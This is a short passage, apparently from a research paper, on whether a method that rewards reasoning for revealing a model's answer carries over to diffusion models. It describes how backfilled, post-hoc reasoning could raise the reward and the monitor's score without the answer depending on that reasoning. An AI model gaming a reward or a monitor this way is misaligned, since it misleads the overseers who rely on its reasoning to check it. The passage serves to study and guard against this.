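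Both of these models are autoregressive, and the method may not work the same way on a diffusion model. The reward measures how much the reasoning reveals about the answer, regardless of which came first, so backfill can also score well. Training could raise the reward, and perhaps the monitor's score, by making the backfill fit the answer more closely. A developer who used the method on a diffusion model would need to repeat the commitment-order and perturbation tests to check whether the answer now depends on the reasoning.
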